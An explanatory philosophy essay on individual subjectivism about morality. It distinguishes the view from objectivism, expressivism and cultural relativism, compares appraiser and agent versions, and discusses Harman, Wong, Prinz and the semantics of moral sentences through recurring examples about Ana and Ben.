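# Individual subjectivism about morality, and whose values an AI should serve

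## What does individual subjectivism claim?

Individual subjectivism is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean, whether they can be true, and what would make them true. Its defenders hold that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to one person's attitudes or moral code. Suppose Ana says that eating meat is wrong and Ben says it is not. If Ana's code forbids eating meat and Ben's permits it, then on this view each speaks truly relative to their own code, and no further fact about meat could show that only one of them is right. The University of Southampton's *Moral Objectivity* uses food to explain the idea that judging something wrong means judging it wrong by one's own standards, just as judging something tasty means judging it tasty to oneself.

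Suikkanen, in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, describes a person's internalised moral standard as roughly what that person is disposed to do and avoid, and which actions tend to arouse blame, guilt, praise or admiration in them. So Ana's moral standard forbids eating meat if she avoids it, would feel guilty after eating it and tends to blame people who do eat it. If she merely dislikes the taste, she only has a preference about food. Some subjectivists appeal instead to idealised attitudes, those the person would have if better informed or more coherent. Cultural relativists use a society's standards instead of an individual's.

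Individual subjectivism claims that no moral standard is correct independently of people's codes, but that moral judgements can still be true relative to a code. J. David Velleman defends the second claim in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, though he has communities in mind rather than individuals. He argues that being wrong for the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, must be a way of being morally wrong, much as being tall for an Mbuti is a way of being tall. Otherwise the relativist is only a nihilist. Individual subjectivism likewise needs "wrong relative to Ana's code" to name a way of being wrong. If the phrase only means "Ana thinks it wrong", people who reject subjectivism can accept it too.

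### Three claims that people run together

Individual subjectivism is the metaethical claim that moral truth depends on a person's moral code. Much confusion about the view comes from conflating it with the descriptive claim that people's moral codes differ, or with the normative claim that each person ought to follow their own code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) draws a similar distinction between empirical, metaethical and normative positions, but it mostly discusses societies, and the usual normative position there is tolerance.

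The claim that each person's moral code is unique does not entail subjectivism, though people who find subjectivism obvious often give it as their reason. The claim is descriptive, and it may well be true, at least if small differences count, but subjectivism is a metaethical claim. An objectivist, who thinks that some moral judgements are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, can agree that no two codes match and conclude that most of them contain mistakes. People have held different beliefs about the shape of the earth without changing its shape. A subjectivist needs a further premise to get from different codes to relative truth, for instance that no rational method could ever settle the differences, and that premise needs its own argument.

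The metaethical claim could also hold if everyone's code were the same. If Ben and everyone else came to have a code that forbids eating meat, "Eating meat is wrong" would be true relative to every code there is. The subjectivist would still say that it is true because of those codes, and that it would become false relative to Ben's if he changed back. *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a diamond that consists of carbon and is worth $1,000. We could all believe that it is not carbon and be wrong, but if we all thought it worth more, it would be worth more. Even when everyone agrees on the price, it still depends on what we think, unlike the fact that the diamond is carbon.

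The normative claim that each person ought to follow their own code is less closely tied to subjectivism than it seems. It is itself a moral judgement, so a subjectivist has to treat it as true relative to some codes and false relative to others. If Ana's code forbids meat to everyone, then relative to her code Ben ought to stop eating it, even if his own code permits it. An objectivist, meanwhile, can accept the normative claim by holding that acting against one's conscience is wrong for everybody. An example from Harman (1978) shows why such a rule need not be relativist. Jack, in England, ought to drive on the left and Mary, in France, on the right, yet both may be subject to one overriding principle, that one ought to drive on the side designated by law and custom. In the same way, "follow your own code" is a single principle that gives Ana and Ben different duties.

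### Objectivism, error theory and expressivism

Objectivists think that at least one of Ana and Ben is mistaken. Error theorists think that moral claims aim at truth but are all false, because nothing has the property of being wrong. Joyce compares this view to an atheist's attitude toward claims about what God loves. Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes rather than report them. In A. J. Ayer's early and blunt version, saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval, so it can't be true or false.

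Expressivism is the rival most easily mistaken for subjectivism, because both tie moral judgement to attitudes. They differ in how they can explain longer sentences, such as "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong". Someone can say this without disapproving of lying at all, so it is hard to see what attitude "lying is wrong" expresses here. Suikkanen points out that subjectivists can easily explain the sentence, because on their view each half has a truth-condition that depends on attitudes, and "if" joins the halves as it does in non-moral sentences. Expressivists cannot give this explanation, because on their view even a simple moral sentence does not get its meaning from truth-conditions, so they have to explain "if" in some other way.

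Subjectivism is also not a form of moral scepticism, the view that nobody has moral knowledge. According to the notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Bernard Williams distinguished several meanings of "merely subjective". One is that moral judgements state or express a person's own attitudes. Another is that nobody can prove moral judgements the way scientists prove theirs. A subjectivist can accept the first and still think Ana knows that eating meat is wrong relative to her code, just as a jeweller can know what a diamond is worth.

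### Why "subjective" and "relative" are different properties

A fact is subjective, in the sense used here, if it depends on somebody's attitudes. A judgement is relative if its truth can change from one person or group to another. These properties often occur together, but either can occur alone. Joyce gives an example of each in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*. Tallness is relative but not subjective, because John is tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player, whatever anyone thinks. Goodness would be subjective but not relative if "X is good" meant "Caesar approves of X" or "the Supreme Court rules in favour of X". It would depend entirely on attitudes or rulings, but the same approval or ruling would settle the matter for every speaker, so Ana and Ben could not both be right about meat.

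Morality can be relative without being subjective. For example, believers in a caste system might hold that different castes have different duties because the universe is built that way, which would make them both relativists and objectivists. Joyce concludes that the opposite of relativism is absolutism (the view that moral truth does not vary with the individual or group), not objectivism.

Individual subjectivism claims both that moral truth depends on attitudes and that whose attitudes matter varies from case to case. Anyone arguing for it must establish both claims. An argument that morality depends on minds doesn't settle whether it depends on Ana's mind, Caesar's or that of an imaginary ideal observer. And even if duties vary from person to person, the variation may have nothing to do with attitudes.

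Philosophers do not all use the same terms. Joyce uses "subjectivism" only for the thesis that a person making a moral judgement reports their own attitudes, and "non-objectivism" for the wider family of views. Individual subjectivism as defined here is broader than Joyce's subjectivism because it leaves open exactly what a moral sentence means.

### Whose code counts?

When one person judges another, individual subjectivism can make the judgement relative to either person's moral code. The appraiser version uses the code of the person making the judgement, and the agent version uses the code of the person whose action is being judged. David Lyons introduced this distinction in 1976, for the codes of groups rather than individuals.

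Suppose Ana's code forbids meat to everyone and Ben's permits it to everyone. The two versions then give these results:

| Judgement | Appraiser version | Agent version |
|---|---|---|
| Ana judges that Ben does wrong in eating meat | True relative to Ana's code | False |
| Ben judges that he does no wrong in eating meat | True relative to Ben's code | True |
| Ana judges that she would do wrong in eating meat | True relative to Ana's code | True |
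| Ben judges that Ana would do no wrong in eating meat | True relative to Ben's code | False |

On the agent version, there is one answer for each act, and bystanders can get it wrong. Ana, for example, is mistaken about Ben's dinner. Kagan makes the corresponding point about societies in *Answering Moral Skepticism*: if the relevant society's code permits an act, the act is permissible, and anyone who denies this is mistaken. On the appraiser version, people can make different judgements about the same act, each true relative to a different code. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* (2009) explains that this is why Lyons thought the appraiser version more exposed to a charge of incoherence. In its example, Alice judges Claudia's abortion wrong and Barbara judges it not wrong. Whether the charge is correct depends on what the two women's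 sentences mean.

Crummett and Swenson argue in *God and moral knowledge* that individual relativism implies that a racist who lives up to a racist code acts rightly, and they reject the view as clearly false for that reason. They define it as the view that the morality of a person's actions depends on that person's own standards, which is the agent version. Their inference is valid against that version. If the racist's code permits what he does, his act is right, and his victims are mistaken when they call it wrong.

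The appraiser version has no such consequence. The blogger travistalks makes this reply to Crummett and Swenson in *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible*, and it seems right as far as it goes. On the appraiser version, the racist's act is right only relative to the codes of people who approve of it. Ana, who does not, can call it wrong, speak truly relative to her own code, and try to stop him. But she cannot appeal to a standard that outranks both codes, and the racist who says "I acted rightly" also speaks truly relative to his. The blogger accepts that offensive moral statements in general can be true in this way, and thinks this harmless because, on the simplest subjectivist reading, it means only that a person who approves of something approves of it. Many critics will not find that reassuring, but their complaint is then about losing a common standard, not about having to endorse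 the racist's conduct.

People are also drawn to the two versions for different reasons. Kalef observes in *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* that those who favour the appraiser version are usually puzzled by moral disagreements that never end, while those who favour the agent version doubt that anyone can have an obligation which nothing could move them to fulfil. In his example, if Stalin could feel remorse for killing innocent people and Hitler could not, an agent relativist could hold that Stalin acted wrongly and Hitler did not. Kalef also argues that neither version entails the other. Everyone in some imaginary world might think a swindler's feelings irrelevant to whether swindling a pensioner is wrong, yet the truth of their judgements could still be relative to the person judging. So even a good argument from disagreement doesn't support the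 agent version.

The appraiser version is more common among philosophers, and it is the one under which Ana and Ben can both speak truly about the same meal.

### Ancestors of the view

Older writers came close to individual subjectivism without stating it, and Suikkanen warns that it is often difficult to tell which version, if any, a historical figure had in mind. Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BCE, declared man the measure of all things. Plato understood this to mean that things are for each person as they appear to that person, a claim that resembles individual subjectivism but covers heat and weight as well as morality. When Socrates sets out the Protagorean position on justice in Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated in 1921), he says that what is just or unjust for a state is whatever that state, rather than each person in it, thinks just or unjust and enacts into law,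 so Ana and Ben share one answer if they live in the same city.

Thomas Hobbes came nearer in 1651. In *Of Man*, the first part of his *Leviathan*, he wrote that a man calls the object of his desire good and the object of his aversion evil, and that such words are "ever used with relation to the person that useth them". This is an individual, appraiser version of subjectivism. But it concerns desire in general and gives no special place to guilt or blame, so it treats calling a dinner good the same way as calling a deed good. Hobbes also limited this private measure to people without a government; within a commonwealth, the sovereign supplies the common rule.

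Edward Westermarck, a Finnish social scientist, defended relativism both as an account of how moralities differ and as a metaethical position, in books published between 1906 and 1932. He traced moral judgements to emotions of approval and disapproval. He also thought that people habitually mistake those emotions for perceptions of objective fact, and that part of his case leans towards error theory. Bertrand Russell's chapter "Science and Ethics", in *Religion and Science* (1935), defends what he called the subjectivity of values. His position is expressivist, though readers often take the chapter for a statement of subjectivism. Russell held that someone who calls a thing good in itself expresses a wish and asserts nothing, so on his account neither Ana nor Ben says anything true, even relative to their own codes.

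## How does it differ from cultural relativism?

Suikkanen treats cultural relativism and individual subjectivism as differing only in scope, that is, in whether a community's attitudes or one person's determine moral truth. If everyone in a community had the same code, both views would give the same verdicts there. They give different verdicts when members of a group disagree, or when one person belongs to groups with conflicting codes.

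### A dissident, a divided loyalty and two neighbours

Suppose Ana says that eating meat is wrong, but nearly everyone in her society eats meat and thinks it permissible. On the simplest form of cultural relativism, her sentence means that most people in her community disapprove of eating meat. That is false, and an opinion poll could prove it. Her sentence would become true if she won over a majority. This is a strange account of dissent, because dissidents usually know what the majority thinks.

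Cultural relativists can allow that a dissident is sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what people in a society think their code says from what its fundamental standards actually imply. If Ana thinks eating meat is wrong and most of her society disagrees, she may still be right by her society's own code. This would be so if the society accepts that causing needless suffering is wrong, and eating meat causes needless suffering. The majority would then have misapplied their code. But this only helps dissidents who can appeal to standards their society already has. If the society's fundamental standards give animals no weight, Ana's judgement is still false. On the appraiser version of individual subjectivism, Ana's judgement is true relative to her own code even if nobody else shares it, and the majority's judgements are true relative to theirs.

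Suppose Clara belongs to a nation whose code permits abortion and a religion whose code forbids it. A cultural relativist can tell her that abortion is permissible relative to the nation and wrong relative to the religion, but she already knows that and still has to decide what to do. If both codes apply to her, abortion seems to be both permissible and wrong for her. An individual subjectivist looks at Clara's own code instead. If she would feel guilty about having an abortion, would blame others for having one, and regards her country's permissive attitude as a mistake, then abortion is wrong relative to her code.

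Finally, suppose Ben, who thinks eating meat is permissible, lives next door to Ana. If they belong to the same society and its code settles the matter, only one of them is right. If Ben belongs to a different moral community, a cultural relativist can say that both are right. An individual subjectivist can say so whichever community Ben belongs to. Cultural relativists can therefore keep the ordinary belief that a moral dispute has one right answer, at least within a society, while individual subjectivists have to give it up for any two people whose personal codes differ on the question.

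### The argument from the group to the individual

Relativism about moral judgements does not have to be about groups. Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, describes a version on which moral judgements make implicit reference to the speaker, some other person, a group or a set of standards. So a relativist who chooses the group needs a reason, and the cases above suggest an argument for choosing the individual instead:

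1. People belong to many groups at once, and the codes of these groups sometimes conflict.
2. No neutral fact determines which group's code counts.
3. Whichever group we choose, some of its members will reject part of its code.
4. Making moral truth relative to each person avoids these problems, so relativists should do that.

Suikkanen illustrates the first premise with his own case. He belongs to the moral communities of Europeans, Finns, Brits, Brummies (people from Birmingham) and academics, among others. On the second premise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that which group has authority over a person is itself a morally significant question. If a cultural relativist says that Clara's nation outranks her religion, that looks like a moral judgement, so by the relativist's own theory it is true only relative to some group's code. Clara's nation may well accept the judgement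 while her religion rejects it, and the relativist would then have to say again which group has authority over her.

The third premise is a factual claim. The encyclopedia compares an older view of cultures, as separate and uniform, to a Piet Mondrian painting, with its clearly bounded shapes. Critics of that view think an animated Jackson Pollock painting would be a closer comparison, because cultures contain many dissenting voices, influence one another and change.

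I find the first three premises hard to deny, but the fourth doesn't follow from them.

An objectivist could accept all three and conclude that relativism itself is the mistake. The argument has more force for someone already committed to relativism, but making morality relative to the individual has a drawback.

### What the individual view gives up

Many relativists like cultural relativism because it leaves room for shared moral truth. It lets them respect the widely held view that morality is more than personal opinion, without believing in objective moral facts. Suppose Ben sees nothing wrong with cheating his customers, but his society's code forbids it. A cultural relativist can say that Ben is mistaken by a standard that applies to both him and his customers. On the appraiser version of individual subjectivism, each customer can truly call the cheating wrong, but only relative to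 their own code. Even if everyone in town condemns Ben, their personal codes just happen to agree, and there is no further moral truth that belongs to the town.

An individual subjectivist must also explain why a moral code has authority over the person who holds it. Ana accepts a rule against eating meat, but accepting a rule is different from being bound by it. Her guilt when she breaks the rule doesn't help much, because it is only another fact about her reactions, and she might wonder whether it is warranted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people sometimes think their own moral values have been mistaken, which suggests that they think those values have an authority beyond being accepted. A subjectivist can appeal to idealised attitudes and say that the rule binds Ana because she would still accept it if she were better informed and more coherent. But she can then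 ask why that hypothetical acceptance should bind her when her present acceptance does not.

Cultural relativists face much the same problem. They might say that a society's authoritative standards are the ones its reasonable and well-informed members would accept, but then it is unclear why reasonable and well-informed outsiders don't count too. Or they might say that the standards bind people who agreed to them. But if a few powerful members dictated the terms, the others may have agreed only out of prudence, and a dissident could fairly object that such an agreement has no moral authority. Since a standard does not gain authority just because more people accept it, the problem specific to individual subjectivism is the loss of shared truth.

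### Harman's agreements

Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish translation of his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", gives the group a more specific role, arguing that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. His thesis covers only what he calls inner judgements, such as the judgement that someone ought to have done something or was wrong to do it. It does not cover judgements that a person is evil or an institution unjust, and he leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

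Harman's examples include a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. He is assigned to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. We can call him a criminal and say it is terrible that such killings happen. But Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the man ought not to kill Ortcutt, because this would imply that our moral considerations carry some weight with him, and they carry none.

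Harman concludes from such cases that the moral "ought" relates four things, which he writes as Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*). This means roughly that the best reasons support agent *A*'s doing *D*, given considerations *C* and *A*'s motivating attitudes *M*. Speakers rarely mention *M* because they usually assume that they share the relevant attitudes with the agent and the audience. Harman then proposes that these attitudes are intentions to keep to an agreement, on the understanding that others intend to keep to it too. The agreement consists in these intentions and lasts as long as people have them, so nobody has to remember agreeing.

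Harman's evidence that morality involves bargaining is that most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. For example, they think a doctor must not cut up one patient and use the organs to save five others. Harman points out that everyone, rich or poor, strong or weak, gains from a rule against harming people. The rich and strong would gain much less from an equally strict rule of mutual aid, because they would provide most of the help and receive little. We should therefore expect a compromise with a strict rule against harm and a weaker duty to help, which is what we find.

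If this is right, an important part of our morality came from dealings between people of unequal power, and nobody could have reached it alone. But Harman presents the explanation as a hypothesis he cannot prove, and an individual subjectivist could accept it. Ana may have acquired her code by bargaining with other people, much as she acquired her language from them, and the truth of her judgements could still be relative to that code.

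Harman's account also leaves more room for dissidents than a majority vote does. He imagines a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts slavery, but other parts of the moral agreement, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that the slaves are subhuman hides the inconsistency. Even relative to the existing agreement, the owners ought to free their slaves. If nothing in the agreement counted against slavery, Harman says, we could still call the society unjust, but it would be inappropriate to call it morally wrong of the owners to keep slaves. He thinks such a society is unlikely, because treating people differently according to whether they were born slave or free is somewhat arbitrary, and this counts at least a little against the practice.

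Harman also has an answer to the problem of choosing a group. He counts people as a group if they share the relevant intentions, so he doesn't need a neutral way to rank nations and religions. In a 1977 book, he considered people who belong to several groups with different conventions, and said that all of those conventions determine their obligations. That explains why Clara has obligations under both codes, but it doesn't help her decide what to do.

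The answer also moves Harman closer to the individual view. In *Rationality in Agreement*, Harman (2009) holds that the moral principles that apply to a person derive from implicit conventions that the person has accepted in dealing with others. So whether a convention applies to Clara depends partly on what she has accepted. The two views still differ, most clearly over a "group" with only one member. Harman allows that a person can reach an understanding with himself, but thinks it supports inner judgements only about that person. His example is a pacifist who thinks it would be wrong for him to take part in killing, but will not say that it is wrong for others. If Ana's rule against meat were a private understanding of this kind, she could say that she ought not to eat meat and that it is bad that Ben does, but not that Ben ought not to. The appraiser version of individual subjectivism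 has no such restriction.

### Wong on cooperation, and Prinz on sentiments

Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, defends the group's importance by appealing to what morality is for. He thinks moralities emerged from human culture because people need to promote and regulate cooperation and to have some coherence among their own motives. Several moralities can meet these needs well, some giving more weight to relationships and community, others to individual autonomy and rights. But not every set of rules can, so Wong concludes that only a limited range of moralities are true or most justified. In earlier work he argued, for instance, that self-interest is so strong in human nature that any adequate morality needs a norm of reciprocity.

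This gives a dissident another way to be right, because her society's acceptance of its norms does not make them true if they fail to meet the constraints that apply to every morality. Those constraints also count against the idea that any personal code is acceptable. A code under which Ana owed nothing to anyone, whatever they did for her, would be a poor basis for living with other people. Still, people can cooperate without identical codes if their codes are compatible enough. Ana and Ben can keep promises to each other and share a fence while disagreeing about eating meat. Even if morality exists to support cooperation, a relativist needs a further argument to show that a group's code, rather than each member's, makes moral judgements true.

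Jesse Prinz combines elements of both views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2007 account holds that an action is right if some observer has a sentiment of approval towards it, and wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval. Since Ana disapproves of eating meat and Ben approves, eating meat would seem to be both right and wrong. The encyclopedia interprets Prinz as holding that the truth of each judgement is relative to the sentiments of the person who makes it, which removes the contradiction and gives his view the structure of individual subjectivism.

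Prinz is a prominent defender of moral relativism and draws on anthropological evidence of differences between societies. This is consistent with tying moral truth to each person's sentiments. If people who grow up together tend to acquire similar sentiments, the same judgements will be true for most members of a culture. Culture would explain why Ana's neighbours agree, but each neighbour's judgement would be true because of that neighbour's own sentiments. This matters for Ana because her sentiments differ from theirs. On Prinz's account, she speaks truly when she condemns eating meat, however many people disagree with her.

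### Is the individual a stable stopping point?

An opponent can also apply the argument against groups to individuals. Suppose Ana ate meat with a clear conscience at twenty and condemns it at forty. She has had at least two codes, and no neutral fact obviously makes one of them *her* code. A person can also be divided at one time. Wong describes growing up Chinese American in the Midwest, with a mother who thought that fulfilling one's responsibilities, above all to family, mattered most. He writes that half of him agreed with her and the other half wanted to be free to pursue happiness. If conflict and dissent within groups are reasons to make moral truth relative to individuals, then conflict and change within individuals seem to be reasons to make it relative to a person at a moment, or even to one side of a divided person.

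Change over time is the easier problem. On the appraiser version, a subjectivist can say that each judgement is true or false relative to the code its maker has when making it. At twenty, Ana says that eating meat is fine, and at forty she says that it was wrong of her to eat it at twenty. Both judgements are true. Plans are harder to account for. Suppose Ana resolves on Monday never to eat meat again, but by Friday her code has changed to permit it. Relative to Friday's code, she does nothing wrong by ordering a steak, and Monday's code has no more authority over her on Friday than someone else's does. That makes it hard to see how anyone could bind themselves by a moral commitment.

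Conflict between values held at the same time is harder for individual subjectivism to resolve. If Clara has fully absorbed both her nation's code and her religion's, any conflict between the two is also a conflict within her own code, so appealing to her own code doesn't settle it.

A subjectivist can reply that a person, unlike a group, has to act as one agent. Some members of a nation can have abortions while others refuse, but Clara can't both end her pregnancy and continue it. She needs a single decision and plans that she will still act on next month. Harman's remarks on practical reasoning support this reply. He thinks that we revise our intentions to make our plans more coherent, and that a person's plan, like a group's agreement, can be defective by its own standards. He also notes that people can't intend to do something they know they won't do. So when Ana forms her resolution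 on Monday, she has to think of the person at the restaurant on Friday as herself, rather than as a stranger whose conduct she is predicting.

The reply gives a good reason to care about the whole person and not only the present moment, but it doesn't show that Clara's code already contains the one answer she needs. She may have to settle the conflict by deciding, and until she does, there may be no truth relative to her code about whether abortion is wrong. Groups sometimes have to act as one too. For example, a country needs one abortion law even if its citizens never agree. If the practical need for unified action is a reason to make moral truth relative to persons, Wong can say that the need for cooperation is a reason to make it relative to groups.

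## What would moral sentences mean if it were true?

Suppose Ana says that eating meat is wrong, and her own moral code, rather than her society's, settles whether she speaks truly. There are still three accounts of what she means. According to simple subjectivism, she is talking about her code. According to contextualism, her code only helps to determine what she is talking about. According to truth relativism, her code comes in later, when somebody assesses what she said as true or false.

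Not every relativist offers a theory of what moral sentences mean. Stojanovic, in *Relativism*, separates the claim that there is no single true morality from claims about moral language, and observes that Harman, Wong and Velleman all defend the former without committing themselves to a theory of meaning. She compares morality to motion. Things move only relative to a frame of reference, and would do so even if nobody had a word for moving. But individual subjectivists hold that some moral judgements are true, so they need some account of what those judgements say, and several objections to the view succeed or fail depending on that account.

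### Simple subjectivism

On simple subjectivism, "X is wrong" means that the speaker disapproves of X. When Ana says "Eating meat is wrong", she is saying that she disapproves of eating meat, and her disapproval makes her sentence true. When Ben answers "Eating meat is not wrong", he is saying that he doesn't disapprove of it, which is also true.

A more careful version replaces disapproval with the speaker's whole moral code. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes such a theory, in which Ana's sentence is equivalent to "According to my moral code, one should not eat meat". The hidden "my" works like the one in "My bicycle is red", which Ana and Ben can both say about different bicycles. Schwarz finds the theory nice and simple but thinks it has well-known problems.

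One oddity is that Ana's sentence is about Ana. If she wonders whether eating meat is wrong, she will probably read about farms and slaughterhouses. On the simplest version of the theory, what she reads can matter only by changing how she feels, because the sentence is only about her feelings.

### Contextualism

James Dreier gave the speaker's attitudes a different role in *Internalism and Speaker Relativism* (1990). He wanted to explain why accepting a moral judgement seems to bring a motive with it, and he drew on David Kaplan's theory of words like "I" and "here".

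Kaplan distinguished a word's character, which is the rule for using it, from its content, which is what it contributes on a particular occasion. Every competent speaker knows the rule that "here" refers to the place where the speaker is, but that place changes from speaker to speaker. In Stojanovic's example, Inma says "I live here" in Paris and Tarek says it in Tbilisi. They follow the same rules, but Inma says that Inma lives in Paris and Tarek says that Tarek lives in Tbilisi. Although the rules are about speakers and utterances, what Inma says is not, and it could have been true even if she had never spoken. Formally, a character is a function that takes a context and returns a content.

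Dreier treats "wrong" as a word of this kind. Roughly, it refers to whatever property of actions the speaker's code condemns. Suppose Ana's code condemns causing needless suffering to any creature, and Ben's condemns causing needless suffering to human beings. Then Ana's "Eating meat is wrong" means that eating meat causes needless suffering. Ben's "Eating meat is not wrong" means that eating meat doesn't cause needless suffering to human beings. Both are talking about the effects of eating meat, not about a code. Ana's code fixes which property she means, but whether her sentence is true depends on animals and farms. If animals turned out to feel nothing, it would be false however strongly she disapproved.

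If individual subjectivism were true, moral sentences would attribute ordinary properties to things. In *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, Dreier (2009) imagines a committed utilitarian called Alastair, who says that imprisoning an innocent person is sometimes permissible. Alastair attributes to the imprisonment the property of being among the options that produce the most happiness. The way he thinks of that property is distinctively moral, but the property itself is not. Similarly, "It rained yesterday" and a sentence giving yesterday's date can state the same fact in different ways. Few people have a moral code as tidy as Alastair's, so for most speakers the property would take many words to spell out.

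Many contextualists use a more elaborate theory for "must" and "ought", which they take from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. As Suikkanen explains it, the context first supplies a set of possible worlds, or ways things could go, that match the available options. In some of them people eat a lot of meat, and in others none. Ana's code then ranks these worlds. Her sentence "We must not eat meat" is true if nobody eats meat in any of the top-ranked worlds.

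### Truth relativism

On both of these accounts, whether what Ana said is true doesn't depend on who is asking. Kölbel (2014), in *Relativism 1*, asks whether the contents of our thoughts must be correct or incorrect absolutely, or whether their correctness might vary with some further factor. Truth relativists say that it varies for moral claims. On their view, "Eating meat is wrong" expresses the same claim whoever says it, and that claim is true relative to some moral codes and false relative to others. In an example Dreier takes from Kölbel's earlier work, Immanuel Kant and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart both assert that it is wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent great public harm. The claim they share may be true relative to Kant's code and false relative to Smart's.

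Some kinds of relative truth are already familiar. The claim that the earth has exactly one moon is true in the actual world and false in a possible world where it has two. If we take "A man has landed on the Moon" to leave the date open, what it expresses is true in 2016 and false in 1926. Philosophers call the world and time at which we evaluate a claim its circumstance of evaluation. A truth relativist adds a moral code to that circumstance.

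But adding a code is not enough to make someone a relativist, as MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, shows with the word "beautiful". What matters is where the code comes from. Applied to "wrong", his definitions give three ways of deciding whether Ana's sentence is true:

- An objectivist checks the claim against the facts of Ana's world and the one correct moral code.
- A moderate relativist, to use Stojanovic's label, checks it against the facts of Ana's world and Ana's code.
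- A truth relativist checks it against the facts of Ana's world and the code of whoever is assessing her sentence, who may be Ben.

Moderate relativism, like contextualism, uses the speaker's code, but the code determines only whether the claim is true, not which claim it is.

An objectivist can also accept that moral claims have truth-values only relative to a code, but always fill in the same code, much as we always use the present time when someone asks whether a man has landed on the Moon. So even strong linguistic evidence that moral claims work this way wouldn't show that individual subjectivism is true. A subjectivist would still have to argue that no code is the right one to fill in.

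Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, describes MacFarlane's view as a double relativity. The context in which Ana speaks fixes what she says, and the context in which someone assesses it fixes whether it is true, so there is no final answer to whether she spoke truly. If Ana thought at twenty that eating meat was fine and rejects that opinion at forty, then on contextualism she has to admit that it was true, provided it fitted the code she had then. On truth relativism, she can assess it by her present code and call it false. People take back old moral opinions in roughly this way, which MacFarlane counts in favour of his theory.

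According to Stojanovic, MacFarlane has not worked the theory out for words like "wrong", though others have. But he and Niko Kolodny have applied it to "ought", using a case that Suikkanen retells. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and you have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block the right one, all ten live, and if you block the wrong one, all ten die. If you block neither, the water divides and only one miner dies. It seems clear that you ought to block neither. But on the Kratzer-style theory, any decent code ranks the worlds where all ten survive highest, and you block a shaft in every one of those worlds, so the theory implies that "You ought to block neither" is false.

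Contextualists can reply that the code should rank options by their expected results, given what you know. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the code gives the right answer for you, which is to block neither. But suppose an adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A says, "No, you ought to block A." On the contextualist theory, her better information gives "ought" a different content, so she isn't contradicting you. On truth relativism, you are both considering one claim, which is true relative to your information and false relative to hers. This is an advantage for truth relativism, but it concerns information rather than moral codes. You and the adviser both want to save as many miners as possible, and an objectivist about morality could accept everything the truth relativist says about the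 case.

It is also unclear what "true relative to Ben's code" means. If it meant only that Ben believes the claim, then, as MacFarlane points out in *The Standard Objections*, nobody could hold a belief that was false for them, and relative truth would be superfluous. Relative truth also has to fit the ordinary rule that "Eating meat is wrong" is true if and only if eating meat is wrong. A relativist can keep this rule, because both sides of it are true relative to Ana's code and false relative to Ben's. But that doesn't explain why fitting a code should count as a kind of truth.

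MacFarlane tries to explain relative truth by its role in assertion, and in particular by what speakers commit themselves to when they assert something, rather than by defining it in other terms. He argues that the rule "Ana should assert only what is true by the code she has as she speaks" can't explain relative truth, because it applies the notion only when the speaker and the assessor share a context. That leaves unexplained what it is for Ana's claim to be false as Ben assesses it, which is the case that makes the theory distinctive.

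With the codes described above, the three accounts compare as follows:

| | Simple subjectivism | Contextualism | Truth relativism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ana says | That she disapproves of eating meat | That eating meat causes needless suffering | That eating meat is wrong |
| What Ben says | That he does not disapprove of eating meat | That eating meat does not cause needless suffering to human beings | That eating meat is not wrong |
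| What makes Ana's sentence true | Her disapproval | The suffering | The suffering, as judged by a code that condemns it |
| What a speaker's code contributes | The subject of the sentence | The property that "wrong" picks out | The standard by which that person assesses any moral claim |

### If Ana came to approve of cruelty

Many people reject subjectivism because it seems to make morality too easy to change. It seems to imply, for example, that cruelty would become right if Ana came to approve of it. Ana, who hates cruelty, would surely reject the sentence "If I approved of cruelty, cruelty would not be wrong." On simple subjectivism, though, the sentence means that if she approved of cruelty, she would not disapprove of it. That is a truism, so she would have to accept a sentence she finds monstrous.

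Suikkanen explains that contextualists can avoid this by holding that Ana's actual code fixes the property even when she talks about imagined situations. As she uses the word, "wrong" refers to causing needless suffering. If she imagines a world in which she enjoys watching dogs being beaten, the beatings there still cause needless suffering, so they are still wrong in the sense she actually uses. "Here" works the same way. If Inma, speaking in Paris, says "If I were in Tbilisi, the rent here would be the same", she means the rent in Paris, even though she is imagining herself in Tbilisi.

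Truth relativists reach the same result differently. For them, the clause "if I approved of cruelty" changes which possible world we are considering, but not the code of the person assessing the sentence. Ana assesses it by the code she has, which condemns cruelty in that world as much as in this one. Even a simple subjectivist could do something similar by saying that "wrong" means "something I disapprove of as I actually am". Ana could then reject the sentence too, though her remark about cruelty in another world would still be about her present feelings.

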